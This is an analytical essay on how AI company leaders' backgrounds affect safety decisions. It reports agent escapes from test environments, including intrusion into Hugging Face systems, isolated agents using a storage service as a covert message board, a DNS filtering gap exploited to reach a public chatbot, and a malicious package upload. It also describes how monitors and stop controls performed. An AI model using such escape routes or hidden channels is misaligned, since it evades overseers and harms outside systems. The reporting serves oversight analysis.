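Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software so they could repair the flaws before attackers learned to find them. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the release. The policy's thresholds mainly concern weapons and the automation of AI research, so the company's leaders had to decide without a rule to apply.

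The people who made the decision were mostly scientists, but their training may not explain it, because the danger was unusually easy to demonstrate. The people who maintain a piece of software can check whether a flaw found by a model is real, and a list of confirmed flaws in major products would alarm almost any executive. Daniela Amodei, who has a literature degree, could explain the reasons well to an audience of business students. It was harder to give up revenue while customers were asking for the model, and scientific training does little to help with that.

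OpenAI soon faced a similar choice under a chief executive who is not a researcher. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks, the first time the company had given any model that rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that the model needed stronger safeguards than its predecessors had. Both companies recognised the danger and limited it, although OpenAI had Anthropic's example to follow.

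The decision on Astra also shows how much power a leader has over the rules. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused some of the work and began rewriting the framework. This was not in itself a breach, since OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before any model reached that level. But Astra might already have reached it when OpenAI announced the rewrite, so the company was revising its standard while a valuable product awaited approval. People outside OpenAI would need considerable expertise to judge whether the new safeguards were adequate rather than just affordable.

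### The escapes and the pauses

In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped the environment where staff were testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. According to 日本時事新聞, it wrote files to an internal service for storing software components, and agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another then used the service as a message board. The service became unstable and failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day.

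OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said it had underestimated what the model could do, and added, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." He had led the research behind OpenAI's reasoning models, so he was the kind of adviser a generalist is supposed to rely on. Even if Altman had known as much as Pachocki, he might have made the same mistake.

A more cautious leader could have ordered monitoring for every model, whatever the experts expected of it, but that would have been expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a run needs, so a 60-day run would take 72 days on the same chips. Someone has to decide whether preventing an unlikely escape is worth that delay. A researcher can estimate the probability better than a generalist can, but the events of July showed that even a very good researcher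 may underestimate it. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning on all its most capable models.

The company stopped some of its training for about two weeks in August. Helen Toner, who helped remove Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign, Axios reported. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety organisation, thought more researchers would have left without it. Altman may therefore have had a practical reason to pause as well as a moral one, because the company depends on its researchers and cannot easily ignore their fears.

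*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports another escape despite the improvements. On 20 September, an agent learning to search for information tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the agent's training run and blocked the route in two places. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the one in July, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

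This time the monitoring worked. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of somebody giving the order. Much of the delay in September may have been spent deciding whether to give that order, which the new control doesn't speed up. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by making a job stop automatically when the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

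A chief executive with a doctorate in machine learning would probably not have found the gap. Attackers have long used DNS to smuggle data out of protected networks, so a good security engineer would know to check it, but people who train models have little reason to learn this. The head of an AI company can hardly be an expert in security too, but they can insist that specialists keep attacking the company's defences. OpenAI now does this by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

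Anthropic had very similar trouble under Dario Amodei. In the summer it reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three escapes, 千龙网 reported. Claude models had reached real servers because an outside partner set up the network wrongly. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two affected companies hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused nonessential training. Companies with very different leaders thus made similar mistakes within months of each other and responded in fairly similar ways.

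### Grok's instructions

Musk's xAI made a different kind of mistake in July 2025 with its chatbot, Grok, which answers people publicly on the social network X. In June, Musk had complained that one of Grok's answers about political violence repeated the views of the established media, and promised to fix it. On 8 July, Grok began to praise Hitler and post antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed a change that had been live for 16 hours. The change included instructions telling Grok not to be afraid to offend politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

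These instructions were in ordinary English, so nobody needed to understand neural networks to see how they might go wrong on a site with many abusive posts. Experience with language models would have helped a little, because people who work with them know that one added sentence can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. But xAI had that experience, since Musk had recruited its founding team from leading laboratories. It apparently had no routine requiring someone to test the change on hostile posts before it went live. There is no public evidence that Musk approved the wording, although it was close to what he had been asking for.

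xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, a day later without publishing a safety report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this openly. Publishing a report takes no expertise from the chief executive, only a willingness to wait until the staff have written it. Of all these decisions, this is the one that more technical knowledge at the top seems least likely to have changed.

### Safety grades and leaders' backgrounds

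The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the companies' safety practices. The grades below are from December 2025.

| Company | Leader | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, researcher | C+ |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, start-up investor | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, researcher | C |
| xAI | Elon Musk, rocket and car maker | D |
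| Z.ai | Zhang Peng, computer scientist | D |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder of Facebook | D |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, engineer and trader | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Eddie Wu, programmer turned executive | D− |

The three companies led by researchers received grades from C+ to D, and the other five received grades from C+ to D−, so a leader's background does not determine the grade. The researchers' companies averaged 1.7 steps higher than the rest (D− to D is one step), but three companies picked at random from these eight would average at least as high as the researchers' companies one time in four.

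The companies differ in more than their leaders, as with the ranking of models. Three of the five lowest grades went to Chinese companies, which work under different laws and have published less about safety in the form Western graders look for. The grades also depend heavily on what a company discloses, so a company that reports its failures may score higher than one that hides them.

A research background might still be worth one step on the scale, which would be a real advantage. But Anthropic and Z.ai, both led by researchers, are four steps apart, and OpenAI and Alibaba are five steps apart. With differences that large and only eight companies, nobody could detect a one-step effect. The table can show little more than the lack of a simple link.

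### Outside auditors

On 3 December 2026, officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, partly to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and to "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted that the agreement is not binding.

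Auditors could have caught some of the failures described above. In July, anyone who compared the models OpenAI was running with those it was monitoring would have found the gap, and doing so takes hardly any knowledge of machine learning. A security specialist might have found the weakness in the DNS filtering. The flattering update would have been harder to catch, because OpenAI had no test for flattery and no rule that required one. An auditor who only checked whether the company had followed its procedures would have approved the update, much as regulators approved the operators' training at Three Mile Island.

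How much an audit limits a chief executive depends on who chooses the auditors and what they are allowed to do. At Anthropic, the trust must approve the reviewers of Risk Reports. Reuters mentioned no such condition for the new auditors, and no requirement that they understand how safety tests fail or have the power to delay a release. If a chief executive can pick the auditor, read the findings first and go ahead regardless, the company still relies mainly on the chief executive's judgement.
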